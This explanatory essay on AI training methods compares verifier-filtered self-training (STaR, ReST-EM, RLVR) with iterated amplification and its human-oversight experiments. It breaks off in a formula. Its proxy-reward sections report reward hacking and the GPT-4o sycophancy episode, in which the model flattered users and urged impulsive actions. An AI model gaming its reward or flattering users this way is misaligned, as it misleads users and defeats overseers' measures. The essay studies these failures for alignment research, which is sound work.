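# Why verifier-filtered self-training is not the same as iterated amplification

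## Where a training signal comes from

Verifier-filtered self-training and iterated amplification both train a machine-learning model on answers it helped to produce. In verifier-filtered self-training, the model attempts many problems, a checker outside the model (such as an answer key or software tests) decides which attempts are correct, and developers train the model on those. This kind of training is now common for language models that do mathematics and programming. Iterated amplification is a proposal for tasks on which no such checker exists. A human answers a hard question with the help of several copies of the model, and the model then learns to give that answer unaided. Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018) described the method in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* and tried it on small algorithmic problems.

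Verifier-filtered self-training and iterated amplification look alike, and people often treat the success of one as good news about the other. Whether it is depends mostly on where each method gets its training signal.

### Learning from a signal

A training signal is the information a learning system gets about how good its output was. It can be a label ("this picture shows a cat"), a numerical reward, or an example to copy. OpenAI's *Learning complex goals with iterated amplification* (2018), a plain-language account of the proposal, points out that machine-learning theory usually assumes the signal is already available and studies how to learn from it. In practice, somebody has to produce the signal, and if it is wrong, the system learns to do the wrong thing.

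A large language model is first pre-trained on an enormous body of text. Developers then refine it through supervised fine-tuning, which trains it to reproduce a smaller set of chosen examples, and reinforcement learning. In reinforcement learning, the model produces outputs, each output receives a reward or a penalty, and training makes rewarded outputs more likely. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes two prominent branches of reinforcement learning. One bases rewards on human preferences. The other, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), suits tasks such as mathematics and code, where a checker can compute the reward. According to the same report, improvements since January 2025 have come increasingly from this refining stage and from extra computation when the model is used, and less from larger models alone. The quality of the training signal therefore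 matters more than it did when improvements came mainly from larger models.

A rationale is the written reasoning a model produces before its final answer, such as the column-by-column working of a long addition. The model may well learn to reproduce the whole rationale, even if the checker tests only the final answer.

Amplification means spending more computation, or combining several copies of a model, to get better answers than one copy gives directly. Letting a model write a rationale before it answers is a modest example. Distillation means training a model to give immediately the answers that a slower process produced. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* uses the word in its usual industrial sense, in which a small "student" model imitates a stronger "teacher", and says that distillation cannot directly advance the state of the art because it needs a teacher that already exists.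 A training loop avoids this limit because its teacher is the current model plus something extra, such as more time, more copies, or a checker that rejects mistakes. Once the student has caught up, developers can add the same extra to the student to get a better teacher.

### Three kinds of signal

Christiano and colleagues sort tasks by the kind of training signal available. Some tasks have an algorithmic signal, meaning that a program can evaluate the result. Go is the standard example, since a few lines of code can count the score at the end of a game. Other tasks have only a human signal. No simple rule decides whether a photograph shows a cat, but a person can label the photograph, and the model can learn from the labels. A person can also judge performance instead of demonstrating the task, for instance by rating how well a car drives. Researchers can then train a second model to predict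 those ratings and use its predictions as the reward.

Other tasks are "beyond human scale", meaning that a person can neither perform them nor judge them well enough to teach them. The 2018 paper's example is designing a public transit system. Developers who want a model to compare two designs could train it to imitate the opinions of human planners, but those opinions may be far from the best available. They could instead train it to predict how transit systems turn out in the long run, but each new data point would take ten years to arrive. Comparing the designs also requires a value judgment that no measurement can settle, such as how to weigh a shorter journey for one district against disruption in another.

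The following grid gives the paper's examples for supervised learning, in which the system learns from correct answers, and for reinforcement learning.

| | Algorithmic signal | Human signal | Beyond human scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised learning | Learning data structures | Classifying images | Long-term prediction |
| Reinforcement learning | Playing games | Driving "well" | Designing a transit system |

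From left to right, the columns order tasks by how hard it is to find out whether an answer was good, not by how hard the tasks are to do. Go is extremely hard to play well but trivial to score, while a small child can recognise a cat even though nobody can write down the rule. The border between the human column and the last one is blurred, because a programmer can confidently review a short function but only parts of a large program.

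### What goes wrong with a proxy

When developers can't get an accurate signal, they usually settle for a proxy, something easy to measure that tends to go along with what they want. Christiano and colleagues give the example of using user satisfaction as a proxy for long-term benefit to society, because a company can survey satisfaction cheaply but not long-term benefit. The two may well go together at first, but a system under strong pressure to raise the satisfaction score may do so by keeping up false appearances or manipulating users into giving high ratings. This is an instance of Goodhart's law, which says that a measure ceases to be a good measure once it becomes a target.

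Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, put the problem in symbols. Let r\*(x, y) be the true value of output y for input x, and r̃(x, y) the proxy reward. The proxy gap is

Δ(x, y) = r\*(x, y) − r̃(x, y).

Reward hacking, in their usage, occurs when training shifts probability towards outputs that score well on r̃ while r\* gets worse.

*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives a numerical example in which a proxy is informative but still misdirects training. A model has three possible outputs, and the reward for each is 0.6 times its true quality plus 0.4 times its score on an irrelevant feature.

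| Output | How often the model gives it | True quality | Spurious score | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 49% | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.62 |
| B | 49% | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.48 |
| C | 2% | 0.4 | 1.0 | 0.64 |

Across the model's ordinary outputs, reward and quality rise together, because A beats B on both and C rarely appears. But C has the highest reward and the lowest quality of the three. How much this matters depends on how strongly one selects for reward. The average quality of a single output is about 0.74. Keeping the highest-reward output from two draws raises the average to about 0.81, and from four draws to 0.84. With a hundred draws and the same proxy, C appears in most batches and is selected whenever it does, so the average falls to about 0.47.

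Experiments with real models show a similar curve. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a 2023 finding by Gao, Schulman and Hilton that optimizing against an imperfect reward model can eventually lower performance as measured by a stronger reward model. Optimizing against a proxy can also fail without lowering performance. In *Better Call Reward* (2026), a study of legal reasoning models, training against a proxy shifted every surface feature of the answers in the intended direction. Over roughly 15,000 reward calculations, the proxy reward rose from −0.5 to +1.7 while the true reward stayed near zero, so the model appeared to improve but got neither better nor worse at the task.

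OpenAI encountered the user-satisfaction problem in a commercial product. On 25 April 2025 it updated GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, and three days later it began withdrawing the update because the model had become noticeably more sycophantic. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the model flattered users, endorsed their doubts and urged impulsive actions. The update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. According to OpenAI, as quoted in Futurism's *Flattening Flattery*, the changes weakened the main reward signal "which had been holding sycophancy in check". The episode is close to what the 2018 paper described, although the evidence is a company's diagnosis of its own mistake, not a controlled experiment, and users could notice this kind of harm within days.

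Developers can partly remedy this by optimizing less, often by adding a penalty when the model drifts too far from its starting point. In the example of the three outputs, this amounts to stopping at four draws. But developers would have to know the true quality to know that four is the right number. Researchers studying language models likewise needed a second, better measure to see that the proxy had diverged from it. For a transit system there is no second measure, or none for ten years, so people would see only the rising proxy.

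Iterated amplification was designed to give developers a better training signal for tasks in the last column, so that they would not have to rely on a poor one.

Checkers also have a proxy problem. Wang and colleagues count the rewards in RLVR among the imperfect proxies because a reward for the final answer doesn't depend on how the model reached it. A lucky guess with an invented justification can score as well as a sound derivation. The problem is narrower than the transit planner's, though, because a sound answer key still shows whether the final answer is right.

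### Two loops with one outline

Verifier-filtered self-training starts with a collection of problems and a checker. The model writes one or more attempts at each problem, usually with a rationale, and the checker accepts some of them. Fine-tuning on the accepted attempts produces the next model, which then attempts the problems again. *STaR* (Zelikman, Wu and colleagues, 2022) is an early and influential version for language models, in which the checker compares the final answer with a known one. *Governance Records as Supervision* (2026), a recent descendant, applies the idea to repairing structured workflows. Its verifier only admits or rejects outputs, and the admitted ones are used for ordinary fine-tuning. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) instead uses the checker's verdict as a reward.

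In iterated amplification, a human overseer splits each question into easier subquestions, copies of the current model answer those, and the overseer combines the results into an answer to the whole question. Hubinger (2020), in *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI*, writes Amp(M) for this procedure, in which a human answers a question with access to a model M, and describes the simplest form of the method as repeatedly training M to imitate Amp(M). As M improves, the human who relies on it should improve too, which should give the next round of training a better target without using an answer key at any point.

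Stripped of their details, both loops follow the same outline: produce better outputs than the model gives directly, at a higher cost; train the model on them; repeat. If Mₙ is the model after n rounds, then

Mₙ₊₁ = Distill(Amplify(Mₙ)).

Iterated amplification requires extra overseer time and many calls to the model, while self-training requires extra attempts that are discarded. If a model has a 10% chance of solving a problem on each independent attempt, it has about a 65% chance of solving it at least once in ten attempts. Training on the successful attempt makes the model more likely to solve the problem on its first try next time.

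Iterated amplification and verifier-filtered self-training are both related to expert iteration, the kind of loop behind the Go program AlphaGo Zero. In that loop, a model learns to imitate the moves that a compute-intensive search finds with the model's help. Christiano and colleagues call iterated amplification very similar to expert iteration, and Zelikman and colleagues name expert iteration as an inspiration for their self-training method. This shared connection makes it easy to conclude that the two loops are one method in different settings, and that the progress of reasoning models has already shown that iterated amplification works.

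There were early doubts about that step. In *A comment on the IDA-AlphaGoZero metaphor; capabilities versus alignment*, AlexMennen (2018) observed that people often compared iterated amplification with AlphaGo Zero, but that they tend to measure a Go program's success on a single axis, without distinguishing capability (how able a system is) from alignment (whether it pursues what its users want). According to OpenAI, the difference is that expert iteration "reinforces an existing training signal", while iterated amplification has to build one from scratch. The formula above leaves this out, because it doesn't specify what makes the output of Amplify better or who can judge that. This raises the question of how much the success of loops that have a checker can show about a loop that must work without one.

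## How iterated amplification builds its signal from human judgment

In the algorithm that Christiano and colleagues published in 2018, a human overseer (H) answers a question (Q) by first asking the model being trained (X) a fixed number of subquestions. H asks them one at a time and reads each reply before writing the next subquestion. Amplifyᴴ(X) denotes H and the copies of X working together, and X trains on the combined system's answers.

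At first X answers at random, so H gets no useful help and Amplifyᴴ(X) does no better than H alone. H can still answer the easiest questions, and X learns to copy those answers. Once X can handle the easy questions, H can use its help to answer slightly harder ones, and X learns those next. If all goes well, Amplifyᴴ(X) stays slightly more capable than X, and X keeps learning to match it.

### Why a human has to take part

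Christiano and colleagues (2018) keep a human in the procedure because "there is no external objective to guide learning". Transit designs have no equivalent of the score in Go, so in practice H decides which of two designs is better by choosing which subquestions to ask and how much weight to give each answer. Christiano and colleagues call the objective "implicit" in those choices.

In the transit example, H might ask X to compare the usefulness of the two designs, compare their total cost, and look for risks. The cost question splits into construction, maintenance, non-financial costs such as disruption, and how to trade immediate costs against distant ones. That trade-off splits again into the interest rate on the debt, the return on other uses of the money, and how strongly people prefer benefits now to benefits later. The first two are factual, but the last is a value judgment, three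 levels down in what looks like a question about accounting. Because X trains on questions at every level, it should learn the value judgments along with the facts. It will also learn H's mistakes, because the procedure doesn't distinguish a careful weighting from a careless one.

### Four processes at once

Asking a person to work through every training question would cost far too much. Christiano and colleagues therefore train a second model, H′, to predict what H would do. H′ learns only how to split questions and combine answers, which should take much less data than learning to solve whole tasks. Training then consists of four processes that run in parallel:

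1. The system draws a question Q from a chosen distribution of questions, and H answers it with X's help. The system stores the full transcript (Q, Q₁, A₁, …, Qₖ, Aₖ, A), where each Qᵢ is a subquestion from H, each Aᵢ is X's reply and A is H's final answer.
2. H′ trains on these transcripts to predict H's subquestions and final answers.
3. The system draws many more questions and answers them with Amplifyᴴ′(X), in which H′ takes H's place. It keeps only the pairs (Q, A).
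4. X trains by supervised learning on those pairs.

Only the first process requires human effort, which has to continue for as long as X is changing, because H reacts differently to good subanswers than to the nonsense X gives early on, and H′ must learn both reactions. The fourth process discards the subquestions and trains X only on questions and final answers, so X can find its own way from one to the other. Christiano and colleagues consider this important because solving the pieces of a problem separately is often much less efficient than solving it as a whole.

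The questions usually concern a large body of information, called the context, such as a hundred-page design document. H never reads all of it, but can ask "primitive questions" about small parts of it. The system answers these with the correct fact instead of passing them to X. The loop therefore receives reliable information about the world from outside, but no outside check on whether an answer to a larger question is right.

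### A worked example: powers of a permutation

One of the five tasks in the 2018 paper is simple enough to follow by hand. A permutation σ of a set of numbers sends each number to a number in the set, with no two sent to the same number. Suppose σ acts on the numbers 1 to 8, sending 1 to 4, 4 to 7, 7 to 2, 2 to 8, 8 to 3 and 3 back to 1, and swapping 5 and 6. Starting at x and applying σ k times gives σᵏ(x). X has to answer questions of the form "what is σᵏ(x)?", and the only primitive question H can ask is "what is σ(x)?"

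H has two rules, one for even powers and one for odd:

σ²ᵏ(x) = σᵏ(σᵏ(x))

σ²ᵏ⁺¹(x) = σ(σᵏ(σᵏ(x)))

Suppose the question is σ⁵(1). Five is 2k + 1 with k = 2, so H uses the second rule. H asks X for σ²(1) and gets 7, then asks X for σ²(7) and gets 8. Finally, H asks the primitive question σ(8) and answers with the result, 3. Applying σ five times from 1 gives 4, 7, 2, 8 and 3, which confirms the answer.

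This works only if X can already apply σ twice. X learns to do so from questions H can answer without help. With k = 1, the two rules turn σ²(x) and σ³(x) into chains of single steps, each of which is a primitive question. Once X has learned to give squares and cubes directly, H can use them to answer questions about powers 4 to 7. X learns powers 4 to 7 from those answers, H uses them for powers 8 to 15, and two more doublings take X to power 63, the highest in the experiment. H's rules never change, and H never makes more than three requests for one answer.

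Splitting the problem saves steps only because of distillation. Following the rules all the way down to find σ⁶³(x) takes 63 single steps, as many as applying σ 63 times in a row. Once X has learned to answer for power 31 directly, H needs only two calls to X and one look-up to reach power 63.

Errors also carry over to higher levels, because an answer about power 8 needs two correct answers about power 4. Christiano and colleagues found, as expected, that Amplifyᴴ′(X) was slightly less accurate at each level than X was at the level below, and that X was in turn less accurate than the Amplifyᴴ′(X) it was copying. As a rough illustration, if answers for powers 2 and 3 are right 99% of the time, mistakes are independent and copying adds none, accuracy falls to about 98% at the next level and to about 85% for powers 32 to 63. In the experiments, X kept training on every level as it moved up,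 so its accuracy at the lower levels could keep improving.

### What the experiments measured

The other four tasks are similar. In each, X gets a context full of small facts and a question that takes many of them to answer.

| Task | What X must find | How H splits the question (simplified) | Calls to H |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permutation powering | The result of applying σ k times | Apply half the power twice | 7,000 |
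| Sequential assignments | The value of a variable defined through other variables | Evaluate the two variables in its definition, then look up the result | 6,000 |
| Union find | The label attached to a connected group of points | Find a point nearer the labelled one, then ask for that point's label | 20,000 |
| Shortest path | The distance between two points in a network | Find the first point on the way, ask for the remaining distance and add one | 24,000 |
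| Wildcard search | The sum of a function over all inputs that fit a pattern | Fill the first blank with 0 and then with 1, and add the two sums | 10,000 |

Christiano and colleagues compared iterated amplification with supervised learning from the true answers. They wanted to find out whether X could do nearly as well without those answers. They did not expect amplification to be faster, since supervised learning had the right answers to copy. X learned to solve the problems in all five tasks, at worst modestly more slowly than with supervised learning.

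Supervised learning needed tens of millions of labelled examples, while iterated amplification used the 6,000 to 24,000 calls to H shown in the table. This saved expert labour because Amplifyᴴ′(X) produced the enormous number of question-and-answer pairs that X trained on. Each pair took between 3 and 10 calls to X and H′. Because X trained on each pair about ten times, producing the pairs used about as much computation as learning from them, which roughly doubled the computation per question.

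Several design choices bear on whether such a loop can stay stable when nobody supplies the right answers. Training started with problems of size 8 and moved towards size 64. The system raised the difficulty whenever X matched at least 85% of the answers in its own training set. Those answers came from Amplifyᴴ′(X), so the decision to raise the difficulty did not depend on whether they were correct. When subanswers contradicted one another or didn't help, H returned a question mark instead of guessing. The system helped H′ with an average of X over roughly the last thousand training steps instead of the latest version, which seemed to make training steadier in early experiments.

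The shortest-path task shows that H's questions to X need not be smaller than the original question. To find the first point on the way from x to y, H asks X that same question. H also gets a second suggestion, either by asking again or by picking a random neighbour of x, and checks that both suggestions are next to x. If both are, H asks X how far each is from y and keeps the closer one. A poor answer from X can therefore still lead to a slightly better one from Amplifyᴴ(X), provided that comparing two suggestions is easier than finding the best one.

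However, no human took part in the experiments. H was always a hand-written program, and a computer could work out the true answer to every task. The researchers used the true answers to measure X's performance and to train the supervised models they compared it with, but not to train X. This setup made the experiments cheap and the results easy to check, but it did not test the harder half of the proposal. Christiano and colleagues acknowledge that the results "don't shed any light on whether humans can decompose interesting real world tasks". They add that modelling a real person's decisions might take a high-quality language model and many more examples than modelling a short program did.

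The experiments made two further simplifications. X learned by copying answers, whereas in many important applications the researchers would expect to learn a reward from Amplifyᴴ(X) and then train X to maximize it. The experiments also began with a distribution of questions that covered every subquestion H might ask. A developer who started with questions about transit proposals would have to notice that X also needs practice at forecasting interest rates and estimating construction costs, and add those questions to the training set.

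### The ideal limit: humans consulting humans

Suppose that X could imitate Amplifyᴴ(X) perfectly and that training went on for ever. X would settle at a fixed point, a state that a further round leaves unchanged. Calling that state X\*, one can write

X\* = Amplifyᴴ(X\*).

X\* answers each question just as H would if H could consult X\*. Christiano calls this limit HCH, a recursive abbreviation of "Humans Consulting HCH". It can be pictured as a person who may send questions to other people, each of whom may do the same, and so on. If each person asks three others, there are 59,049 people ten levels below the first person. Hubinger notes that training would reach HCH only with infinite data, an infinitely large model and infinite training time.

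HCH, which no one proposes to build, is useful for splitting a difficult question into two. The first is whether such a tree of people would give good and safe answers, and the second is whether a real model trained by iterated amplification would come close to the tree. The first depends partly on the people in the tree. Hubinger points out that they might carry out a harmful policy by accident or on purpose. He hopes that developers can control this, since they choose the people and can tell them how to work.

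However, more than one X can satisfy this definition. In a comment on paulfchristiano's *Humans Consulting HCH* (2018), cousin_it objected that the process probably has many fixed points, some of which might be weird. In the extreme case where H passed every question on to X unchanged and repeated the reply, any X would satisfy the equation, including one that answered "seven" to everything. In permutation powering, only the correct answers satisfy the equation, because H's rules only produce subquestions about smaller powers and the chain ends in facts that the system looks up. A person who splits up a question about economic policy has no such guarantee, because the subquestions may not get easier and may lead back to the original question.

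### The assumption that splitting helps

Iterated amplification depends on Amplifyᴴ(X) being better than X. Christiano and colleagues' key assumption is that a human can coordinate several copies of X to perform better than a single copy. If this assumption fails at some stage, X has nothing better to imitate and stops improving.

Christiano and colleagues argue that the copies of X need not collaborate efficiently. If ten copies working together do only 10% better than one, X can still learn from them, and the next round can build on that improvement. The copies can also work one after another, so a task that is hard to do in parallel can still be split into successive steps. They also don't have the rival interests and office politics that slow down human teams. Christiano and colleagues take as support the fact that human organizations have all these handicaps and still often achieve much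 more than individuals do.

The comparison with organizations is suggestive, but it leaves out the later stages of training. A manager usually understands much of what the staff are doing, but in iterated amplification X is supposed to become far more capable than H. H must still combine X's answers into something better than X would have said alone. According to the paper, X can eventually help with this too, by suggesting subquestions and weighing considerations. H then relies on X for decisions that were meant to convey H's judgment to X.

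*Challenges to Christiano's capability amplification proposal* raises a different objection, which is that copies of an agent that each run for at most a day may not together achieve what one agent could by thinking for much longer. A person who spends years on a subject builds up an understanding that may not fit into notes for a successor. Hubinger raises a similar worry about intuition. If hard problems need flashes of insight that trees of people can't reproduce, iterated amplification would fall short on the tasks for which people want advanced AI. But he expects it to perform competitively as long as people with suitable training can always break a hard task into easier ones. In the discussion of the first objection, Christiano describes his aim as starting with weak agents that do no harmful optimization internally, combining them in a way that adds capability without adding harm,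 and repeating. This plan for keeping the system safe assumes that combining the agents adds capability.

These arguments are hard to settle without experiments, because they depend on how much of the work in a given field people can divide up.

### Summarizing books from the bottom up

OpenAI made the nearest attempt with real human judgment in 2021. In *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback*, Wu, Ouyang and five colleagues, including Christiano, trained versions of GPT-3, the company's large language model at the time, to summarize whole novels. The novels averaged over 100,000 words, but GPT-3 could take in only 2,048 tokens (word fragments) at once. A person needed more than 12 hours to read a book and about an hour to summarize it, over fifty times as long as a single task in the researchers' method.

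The method first cut a book into passages of around 600 tokens, which gave about 200 passages for a typical book. The model summarized each passage. A program then joined 10 to 13 of those summaries together, and the model summarized the result. This continued up a tree, usually for three levels above the passages, until one summary covered the whole book. At each level, the model also received as many earlier summaries as would fit, as context for the story so far.

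Human labelers supplied the training signal for the individual steps. Some wrote summaries for the model to imitate. Others chose the better of two summaries, and the researchers trained a reward model on those choices and used it for reinforcement learning. At the upper levels, the labelers worked from summaries a model had written, so they could judge a summary of a long stretch of the book without reading that stretch. This is amplification in the sense of the 2018 paper, because the model's help let a person reach a judgment faster than they could have alone.

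The researchers trained the model from the bottom of the tree upwards, starting with the first passages of each book, then adding the summary directly above those passages, and finally using the entire tree. They moved to the next stage when the model seemed good enough.

The test used the 40 most popular books of 2020 on Goodreads, none of which the model had seen. Two labelers read each book, wrote their own summaries and rated the other summaries from 1 to 7. Just over 5% of the best large model's summaries received a 6 and over 15% received a 5, scores that human summaries also sometimes got. On average, the model's summaries were much worse than the human ones. Reinforcement learning from comparisons clearly beat imitation alone for the large model, but the gain was smaller for the smaller model.

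A model trained only on the first passages and the one summary above them did about as well on whole books as a model trained on the full tree. The last full-tree model was noticeably worse than the one before it. Wu and colleagues considered poor sampling of tasks, chance and a bug in the code as possible causes, but could not explain why. They also noticed that labelers agreed with each other less when the lower summaries they worked from were less coherent, so the human signal got worse towards the top. Iterated amplification needs training at each new level to add something, but here most of the model's skill at the higher levels came from generalizing what it had learned near the bottom.

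Some of the errors came from splitting the book up. In one passage of *Pride and Prejudice*, someone asks for the heroine's hand for a dance, and the model, which could not see the wider scene, reported a proposal of marriage. Small signs of growing love or resentment were lost because each was too minor to include in the summary of its own chapter. Labelers could not correct these errors at higher levels because they judged each summary only against the model's input, which at those levels consisted of other summaries. A summary could therefore get top marks while repeating a mistake from a lower level. Wu and colleagues would have preferred labelers to judge against the book itself, but decided against it because of the models' short memory and the extra complexity.

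A side experiment suggests that the fixed way of splitting was part of the problem. The researchers tested whether they could answer questions about a story from its summary. When they gave the model the question at every step of the tree, they could answer 29 of 100 questions correctly from the resulting summaries. With ordinary summaries, which the model had written without being given the question, they could answer 10. The sample was small and the researchers marked the answers themselves, but the difference is large. In full iterated amplification, H chooses subquestions to suit the question at hand, which the summarizing program could not do.

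Wu and colleagues call their method a specific instance of iterated amplification, with a fixed decomposition and training that starts at the leaves. They also left out distillation, which here would mean training a model to go from a whole book to a summary in one step. That would have required a model that could read a whole book at once, and it would have saved little computation because most of the work was at the bottom of the tree. The project therefore showed that people can supervise a long task through its parts with a fraction of the usual effort, but not that a model can learn to do the whole tree's work itself and then serve as a stronger assistant for the next, taller tree.

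### Work since 2021

Later researchers have split tasks more often than they have run the loop. *Human-AI Complementarity (2025)* lists iterated amplification among techniques "not yet evaluated on realistic tasks". *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026) describes the work on novels as an early success on a realistic task, so the 2025 description is a little strict if that work counts. *Automated alignment is harder than you think (2026)* still treats the general approach as one that developers could use. They would split a vague task into parts that people can check, then use those judgments to assess the whole. The paper names iterated amplification as one of several proposals for doing so.

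Some successors change the human's job. *Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight (2026)*, which cites both the 2018 paper and the book project as inspiration, breaks a complex request into a tree of small decisions. Users only choose between options or rank them, and the system combines their preferences, so nobody has to understand the whole task. *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision (2025)* keeps the task whole and divides the supervisors by field of expertise. Each expert can rule out some answers, though none can confirm the right one alone. The paper recommends this approach for tasks that do not split easily, where iterated amplification would struggle most.

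Two studies from 2026 bear on whether splitting a question helps people answer it. In the experiment by Xu and colleagues, OpenAI's GPT-5-mini broke each question into subtasks, answered them and stated how confident it was in each answer. People answered the subtasks on which its confidence was low, and the model combined everything into a final answer. On the questions where the model was least confident overall, accuracy rose by 25 percentage points for questions about long texts and by 10 for questions that required searching for facts. It did not rise on three sets of questions about deception. Xu and colleagues suspect that those subtasks divided up the content of a conversation but did not address whether the AI in it was being deceptive. The gains rest on few questions, since the long-text set contributed only about 30. Still, the pattern fits the older worry that some judgments depend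 on the whole and cannot be made from its parts.

Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, tested a similar method on a much larger scale, with 3,957 questions related to AI safety and 416 human raters across all conditions. Google's Gemini model split the questions into subtasks and filled in the answers it was confident about. The majority view of three raters was correct 62.5% of the time without help and 64.5% with the subtasks. But on questions that Gemini got wrong when working alone, the raters' accuracy fell from 36.2% to 21.8%, while on questions it got right, their accuracy rose by 11.5 points. On one set of questions about culture, the model had already filled in 96% of the subtasks, so people mostly reviewed its answers. Shi and colleagues caution that the comparison does not show that the assistance caused the changes in accuracy.

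In both studies the model split the question and combined the answers, while the person filled in or checked the parts. Iterated amplification reverses these roles, because the objective is supposed to come from the overseer's choices about how to split and combine. The results therefore test it only indirectly, and neither experiment trained a model on the assisted answers and repeated the process. Still, the drop in corrections would be a serious problem for an overseer who relies on copies of X. X learns to reproduce whatever the assisted human concludes, so any error the human accepts from X becomes part of X's next round of training.

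## Self-training filtered by known answers and tests

Verifier-filtered self-training checks a model's outputs against known answers or tests, which somebody has to supply in advance. No overseer judges the outputs, so a mistake can't be accepted just because it sounds plausible to one. STaR (Self-Taught Reasoner), a 2022 method by Zelikman and colleagues, is the easiest version to follow, and most later versions change only a few of its steps.

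### STaR step by step

STaR needs a pre-trained language model M, a large set of problems with known final answers, and about ten worked examples with written rationales. Each round goes as follows.

1. The current model reads the worked examples and a problem, then writes a rationale r̂ and a final answer ŷ. In the first round, the current model is M itself.
2. A program compares ŷ with the known answer y. If they match, it stores the problem, the rationale and the answer.
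3. If they don't match, the model tries again with the correct answer marked in the question. If it now writes a rationale that ends in that answer, the program stores the rationale without the hint, as though the model had got there unaided.
4. The researchers fine-tune M on everything the program stored in this round.
5. The fine-tuned model becomes the current model and the next round begins. The loop stops when accuracy levels off.

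One sample question asks where you put your grapes just before checking out, and the five choices include "mouth", "fruit market" and "grocery cart". For the retry in step 3, the word "correct" appears next to "grocery cart", and the model has to explain why that is the answer. Zelikman and colleagues call this rationalization. It works because an explanation is often easier to find when the answer is given.

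Step 4 goes back to the original model every time because training one model round after round on the same problems risks overfitting, where the model memorizes those problems and does worse on new ones. So only the stored text passes from one round to the next, and it improves because a better model wrote it.

Nobody reads the rationales. The method assumes that rationales leading to right answers are, on the whole, better than those leading to wrong ones.

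### Why discarding failures is a learning rule

STaR tries to raise the expected number of training problems that the model gets right. Write 1(ŷ = y) for the indicator, which equals 1 when the answer is correct and 0 when it isn't. The objective is

J(M) = Σᵢ E[1(ŷᵢ = yᵢ)],

where the sum runs over the problems xᵢ and the expectation over the rationales and answers that M might write.

To improve the model, one needs the gradient of J, the direction in which to change the model's parameters so that J rises fastest. Changing the parameters changes the probability p that the model writes a particular rationale and answer, but it doesn't change whether that answer is correct. Since ∇p = p · ∇log p, the gradient is

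∇J(M) = Σᵢ E[1(ŷᵢ = yᵢ) · ∇log p(r̂ᵢ, ŷᵢ | xᵢ)].

The term ∇log p(r̂, ŷ | x) is the direction in which ordinary fine-tuning on that rationale and answer would move the parameters. The indicator multiplies it by 1 for a correct attempt and by 0 for a failed one. The formula belongs to a family of reinforcement-learning methods called policy gradients. Following it means fine-tuning only on the correct attempts, which are the ones the filter in step 2 keeps.

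STaR follows this formula only approximately. The model makes one attempt per problem, choosing the most likely word at each step, whereas the formula uses a random sample of attempts. STaR also takes many training steps on the same batch of stored text. The hinted rationales come from a model that has seen the answer, so they are not samples from the model in the formula.

### The results on GPT-J

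Zelikman and colleagues tested STaR on GPT-J, an openly available model with six billion parameters. Given only worked examples, it added two-digit numbers correctly less than 1% of the time. After one round of training with hints, it got 32% right, and after 16 rounds it reached 89.5% on sums of up to five digits. Without hints, it generally failed at sums of one length until it could do sums one digit shorter. When the researchers later added longer sums to the training, the model also solved many nine- and ten-digit sums, which it had never seen.

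The other two tests used questions in ordinary language. CommonsenseQA contains five-choice questions about everyday life. GSM8K contains grade-school math word problems that take two to eight steps of calculation.

| Version of GPT-J | CommonsenseQA | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| Worked examples in the prompt, no training | 36.6% | 3.1% |
| Fine-tuned on final answers alone | 60.0% | 5.8% |
| STaR without hints | 68.8% | 10.1% |
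| STaR with hints | 72.5% | 10.7% |

On CommonsenseQA, this put GPT-J almost level with a version of GPT-3 about thirty times its size, which scored 73.0% after fine-tuning on the answers. These results are now dated, but they showed that a model could learn more from its own filtered rationales than from the bare answers, even though, apart from the handful of worked examples, the answers were the only outside information it received in either case.

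### Later variants

Yuan, Yuan and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Relationship on Learning Mathematical Reasoning with Large Language Models*, used no hints and drew many more attempts. Their method, rejection-sampling fine-tuning, starts with a model already trained on human-written solutions to GSM8K. The model attempts every training question 100 times. The researchers discard attempts with a wrong final answer or a miscalculated equation, and keep only one of any that use the same list of equations. They then fine-tune the original pre-trained model once on the human solutions and the remaining attempts.

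This raised the GSM8K accuracy of a LLaMA model with 7 billion parameters from 35.9% to 41.7%, but left that of a 33-billion-parameter model almost unchanged (54.6% before, 54.5% after). On the average question, the larger model got about 89 of its 100 attempts right, but those contained fewer than three distinct solutions. The smaller model got 53 right, with more than five distinct solutions. Variety among the accepted attempts mattered more than their number, and a model that had overfitted its training questions produced little variety.

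Singh, Co-Reyes and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond Human Data*, returned to repeated rounds. Their method, ReST-EM, draws 32 attempts at each mathematics problem or 64 at each programming problem, keeps up to ten correct ones per problem, fine-tunes the original model on them and repeats. They describe the loop as an instance of expectation-maximization, a standard statistical procedure that alternates between two steps. In the first step, the procedure reweights the model's own outputs by their reward:

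q(r̂, ŷ | x) ∝ 1(ŷ = y) · p(r̂, ŷ | x).

In the second, the model trains to match q. The formula shows how little the filter adds on any one problem. Suppose 6% of a model's attempts reach the answer by algebra, 2% by trial and error, and 92% fail. A student that matched q perfectly would use algebra 75% of the time and trial and error 25%. Both methods are now more than twelve times as common, but their ratio is still three to one, and a method the model never used is still missing. Anything beyond this has to come from generalization, as when GPT-J's practice on shorter sums helped it with longer ones.

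With Google's PaLM 2 models, ReST-EM raised test accuracy on MATH, a set of competition problems, by about six points. Three rounds did better than a single round with three times as many attempts (41.9% against 40.3%), so some of the gain came from having an improved model write the next batch of attempts. But on programming problems, most of the gain came in the first round, and a second round lowered test performance. Singh and colleagues suspect overfitting, since the programming set was only a third the size of the MATH set.

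Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) also learns from the failures. The Chinese company DeepSeek described an influential example in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). Its experimental model R1-Zero made 16 attempts at each question, and a program rewarded each attempt for a correct answer and for keeping to the required format. The training algorithm then compared each reward rᵢ with the other 15:

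Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the group) / (standard deviation of the group).

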